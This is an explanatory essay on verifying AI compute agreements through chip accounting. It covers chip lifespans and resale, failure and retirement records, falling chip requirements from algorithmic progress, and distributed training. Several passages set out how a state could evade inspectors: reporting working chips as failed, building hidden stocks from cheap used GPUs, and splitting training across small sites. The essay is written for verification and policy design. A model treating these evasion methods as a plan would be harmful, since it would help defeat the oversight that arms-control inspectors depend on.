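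How soon this happens is disputed. Before the current AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. Epoch AI now puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say that Google still runs its own AI chips at full use after seven or eight years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more.

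Developers stop using chips for the largest training projects sooner. Epoch AI studied five designs released since 2017 and found that developers last used each one to train one of the ten largest models a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. At the median, a chip bought two years after release would have had about two years of such use.

Many retired chips are resold. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *DumpsterCluster* that Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 in 2018, now sells for about $60 in bulk. They stress-tested used V100s, removed the weak ones, and ran a cluster of 128 for a year. Only one GPU failed, but in a sample of that size, this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% a year.

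A state could buy such chips to build a hidden stock. Eight V100s are rated for as many operations per second as one H100, so about 790,000 of them would match 100,000 H100s. At $60 each they would cost $47 million, if anyone could find that many at that price. They would also need about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, making the site harder to hide. In Cao and colleagues' tests, however, matching one H100 took even more V100s, about 17 for a small language model and 210 for a larger one. Old chips therefore matter less than their number suggests, but inspectors still have to account for them.

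### What turnover does to the ledger

A broken chip can create several entries in a chip balance. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs where staff test suspect machines, then repair confirmed faults or return the hardware to its maker. A chip returned to a foreign maker is an export, and its replacement is an import with a new serial number. The paper omits the total number of memory failures of the kind it studied because that figure is confidential.

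Even an honest owner's records can be messy. The Titan supercomputer held fewer than 19,000 GPUs at a time, but its failure data cover more than 30,000. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026), which appears to use Titan's logs, had to resolve overlapping installation and removal records and allow for GPUs that staff had moved and reused.

Uncertainty about failure rates also lets a dishonest operator report working chips as failed. If 1% of an operator's million chips fail in a year, but inspectors would accept 9% as normal, the operator could report 90,000 failures instead of 10,000 and secretly keep 80,000 working chips.

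Retirements could add even more entries. In a steady stock of a million chips with a four-year life, 250,000 are retired each year. If inspectors could not confirm what happened to 2% of those, they would lose track of 5,000 chips a year, or 20,000 over four years. Plutonium does not need replacing every few years, because it hardly decays.

For now, rapid growth limits how much retirements affect a count of AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to have little effect on its estimate of the world stock. If the stock grows 2.6 times a year, chips sold more than four years ago make up about 2% of the total. Retirements would matter more under an agreement that stopped this growth, because most of the remaining chips would be old within a few years. But owners would also have less reason to discard old chips if they could not buy better ones.

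### The number of chips that matters keeps falling

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. It improves when they find better model designs, training methods or data. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the factor at about 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

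The highest estimates are for how quickly later developers match a result someone else has already achieved. Catching up is easier because developers know the result is possible and can often learn from published methods or the earlier model's output. A secret programme trying to match a known model would have the same advantages, so these estimates may fit it better than estimates of progress at the frontier.

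All the estimates are uncertain, partly because researchers have few pairs of models that differ only in their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation and found yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 on its capability scale.

If a capability takes N₀ chips today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

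N = N₀ / gᵗ

This assumes the same type of chip and the same training time. The table starts from 100,000 chips.

| Yearly reduction factor (g) | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 33,300 | 11,100 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 16,700 | 2,800 | 77 |
| 60 | 1,700 | 28 | Less than one |

Nobody has shown that a sixtyfold rate could last for four years, and a model still has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it. But even at the threefold rate, a count soon becomes too coarse. Under the 3.29σ rule, inspectors can tolerate a standard error of 3% in the books if they want to detect 100,000 chips missing from a million. After two years they would need 0.34%, and after four years 0.04%, which is nearly as strict as the 0.03% needed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at the illustrative reprocessing plant.

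Breakage does little to offset this. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and 9% of those still working fail each year. About 69,000 would still work after four years, but with threefold yearly gains they could do work that would have required more than 5 million chips at the start.

The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg since the 1970s because plutonium's nuclear properties don't change. Critics want that figure reduced several-fold, but an equivalent figure for chips could fall by that much in a year or two.

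The threefold rate may not apply to a small hidden cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain depends on the amount of computation, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models. Some methods save a large share of the work only in very large training runs. If so, a small cluster would benefit less, and progress might slow if an agreement stopped developers from building larger clusters.

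A cap on chips would not stop algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s. Researchers can discover a method on a few chips even if it helps mainly when used on many.

### Fixed limits and relative leads

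A hidden stock of chips looks less threatening if the concern is that one country might overtake others. Everyone can use better algorithms, but the leaders also keep buying more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. At that rate, a hidden cluster that matched the leader today would have about 16% of the leader's performance after two years and 2.5% after four. Epoch AI reports that new flagship Nvidia chips account for most of the computing power in Nvidia's installed chips within three years of their release.

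Counts in H100-equivalents may understate how quickly old chips fall behind. According to Epoch AI, the world's raw computing power grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times.

Whether a legal threshold for training compute should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the rule should cover only the most advanced models. If the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

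The relative view suits export controls that aim to preserve a lead, or an agreement that keeps rivals roughly level while both keep building. Under this view, an old error in the count matters less each year. An agreement to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous capability needs the absolute view. Barnett describes one that would ban training above a set amount of computation and monitor all but the smallest clusters. He warns that the permitted amount would have to fall over time, and that counting chips would eventually become useless if a single consumer GPU were enough to reach the dangerous capability.

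The relative argument is also weaker under the strictest agreements, because it assumes that lawful stocks keep growing. If every party stopped buying chips, a hidden cluster would stay the same size relative to lawful stocks, and it would gain an advantage if only its owners kept improving their algorithms.

Inspectors therefore have to start with a wide margin or make the count stricter every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring a large amount of computing power from the start or expanding the amount later. The problem is modest for a six-month pause, since a threefold yearly efficiency gain would only reduce the number of chips needed for the same work from 100,000 to about 58,000. For a pause longer than a few months, Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict research. Inspectors could interview researchers,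 but they could not account for ideas the way they account for nuclear material.

### Training across many small sites

Distributed training would let a state split a large project among sites that each look unimportant. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish this from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute computing power. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and help developers stay below legal limits.

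In ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. Sending one full set of changes over a link of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time when the sites exchange changes after every step, but only 14% of the time when they do so every 100 steps. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange over the same link would take more than four hours, so its owners would need faster links, better compression or less frequent exchanges.

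Ansari reports that developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but considers it unclear whether the method can keep pace with the largest models. An agreement would probably target models far larger than 10 billion weights.

Memory also sets a rough lower limit on the size of each site. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a full copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A project with 100,000 H100s could therefore use at most 500 sites, unless it split each copy of the model between sites, which would require much more communication. Barnett accordingly suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Governments could also lower the number of chips a site may have without monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for regular exchanges of data between sites, although a skilled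 operator might disguise these exchanges.

Distributed training reduces the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find, but not the total number of chips a project needs. Five hundred sites with 200 chips each could escape a search for large buildings or heavy electricity use, but a count checked against a complete register would still show 100,000 chips missing. If efficiency tripled each year, however, the same project would need only about 11,100 chips after two years, or 56 sites of 200.
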